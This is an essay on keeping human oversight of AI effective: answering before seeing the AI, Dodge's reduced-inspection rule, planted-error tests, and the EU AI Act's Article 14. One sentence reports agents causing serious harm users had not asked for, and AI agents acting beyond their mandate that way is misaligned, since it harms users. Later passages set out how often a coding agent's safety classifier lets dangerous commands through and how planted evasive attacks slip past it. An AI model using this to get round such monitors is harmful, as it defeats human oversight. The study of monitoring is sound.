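If reviewers have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, they have something to compare it with. This could have helped the Berlin students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, since they probably had the skill to find the right one but never used it.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to slow people's access to an AI's advice. They asked 199 online participants to make a meal healthier by replacing one ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to wait before the suggestion appeared, or saw it only if they asked. Participants in these slower designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw the advice immediately.

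Participants also disliked the slower designs, and gave the worst ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. The dislike is a serious problem for long-term use, because people tend to switch off safeguards they dislike if they can, as many programmers have done with permission prompts. An employer can require people to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, but can't stop them from typing a careless guess to reach it.

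The MIT Media Lab's month-long study of false news is a partial test of whether making a judgment before consulting a language model keeps people's own judgment accurate. Participants judged every item themselves before discussing it with a chatbot, but their unaided accuracy at the end of each session still fell over the month. Judging first was therefore not enough to maintain their performance. The study had no group that saw the chatbot's view first, so it can't show whether judging first helped.

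Having reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the AI's takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save. If a reviewer needs 5 minutes to reach her own answer and 1 minute to read the AI's, doing both takes 6 minutes per item instead of 1. Requiring both for a random tenth of items would add only half a minute per item on average and would keep her in practice. Answering first also suits short judgements, such as a diagnosis or a grade, better than long outputs. If a programmer had to write the whole program before reading the agent's version, the agent would be pointless, but she can write down what the program should do with a few difficult inputs and then check whether it does.

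### Checking less after a clean run

Most organisations will want to check less as a tool proves itself. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a rule for doing this with factory goods. Applied to AI outputs, it works as follows:

1. The reviewer inspects every output until she has found i in a row without an error.
2. She then inspects only a random fraction f of the outputs.
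3. As soon as she finds an error in the sample, she returns to inspecting everything, until she again has i clean outputs in a row.

The rule removes her discretion. It reduces checking when the tool is good, increases it when the tool gets worse, and takes no account of how much she trusts the tool. But it responds only to the errors she recognises. If a share e of outputs are wrong and she recognises a share d of the errors, an output looks clean to her with probability 1 − e × d. Over a long period, the average share of outputs she inspects is

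f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − e × d)^i)

The term (1 − e × d)^i is the chance that i outputs in a row look clean. It rises as she misses more errors, so she inspects less. The table assumes that 5% of outputs are wrong and that she switches to sampling 10% of them once 50 in a row look clean.

| Share of errors she recognises | Outputs inspected per 1,000 | Errors caught, out of 50 | Errors she would catch by inspecting everything |
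|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 591 | 30 | 50 |
| 80% | 461 | 18 | 40 |
| 17% | 145 | 1 | 8 or 9 |

Under Dodge's rule, a reviewer who recognises 17% of the errors she looks at catches about fifteen times fewer errors than one who recognises 80%, even though her recognition rate is only about five times lower. Because she misses most of the errors she looks at, her record looks clean, and the rule then lets her check less. The rule also rewards carelessness, since a reviewer who skims reaches the lighter workload sooner.

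A company can partly correct for this by planting errors to measure how many each reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 17%, the company can require about 240 clean outputs in a row, instead of 50, before ending full inspection. She would then inspect as much as a reviewer who catches 80%. She would still miss most of the errors in the outputs she inspects, so finding out why would be better. The company should also restart full inspection after every update.

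### Fewer decisions and an automated first review

People might check more carefully if they had fewer things to check. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual commands, and clinicians who receive fewer reminders accept a larger share of them. Neither comparison proves that having fewer decisions makes people more careful, but a person with five important decisions to make in a day can spend ten minutes on each, which is impossible with five hundred.

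When people review only some actions, something else has to review the rest. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does this. In Anthropic's seeded-error test, the classifier blocked many more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. The testers' blocking rate also fell as sessions went on, while the classifier's did not.

The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have blocked about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, so routine human approval on top of the classifier would have added a great many interruptions and very little protection.

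Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Another model judged that serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An automated reviewer then needs checking too, and reading a sample of the commands it allows is a poor way to do it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous ones. About one in 9,000 of the commands it allows will be dangerous, so someone who reads 500 of them has only about a 5% chance of seeing any. Planting dangerous commands works much better. With 100 of them, a company could estimate a blocking rate of around 89% to within about 6 percentage points, and software can run the test every night without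 tiring anyone.

The planted commands should include ones designed to get past the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier at first missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Even a successful update can therefore cause the classifier to miss a few attacks it used to catch, which a company would find only by repeating the old tests along with the new ones.

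People still have to judge the hardest cases. Claude Code returns to manual approval when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A user who has seen few approval prompts for months must then judge an unusual command with little recent practice. Reminders don't reliably keep users ready, since Tesla drivers learned to satisfy their cars' attention reminders while watching the road less. Occasionally showing users a deliberately flawed command, then explaining what was wrong with it, would give them some practice.

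### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most everyday use of AI at work, such as drafting emails with an ordinary chatbot, is not high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't cover it.

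The date Article 14 takes effect depends on an amendment. The Act as passed in 2024 applies it from August 2, 2026, to high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2, 2027, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. An organisation making plans in late 2026 needs to confirm which timetable is in force to know whether the duty already applies.

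The awareness requirement is the weakest part of Article 14, because the Berlin students showed that an overseer can know a system may fail and still look at an error without noticing it.

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This is a stronger safeguard because it requires a specific action rather than a state of mind. The second check adds less if both people tend to be fooled by the same faces.

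Ben Green (2022) objects to this approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After examining 41 such policies, Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and letting them blame the person nominally in charge when something goes wrong. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to put the decision to public review.

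People do sometimes correct a faulty system. Call workers in Allegheny County often made up for wrong risk scores, and the county would have lost that protection if it had removed their authority to depart from the score. But these workers had independent information and experience from before the tool existed. Their success supports human oversight where workers have both, which is close to what Green asks agencies to demonstrate.

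Article 14 could accommodate much of this criticism because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", not merely that someone is assigned to do so. It sets no minimum detection rate, but a regulator could ask providers to report the rate their overseers achieve. Providers could measure this by planting errors in the system's output and counting the share that overseers catch, both when they are new to the system and after a year of using it.
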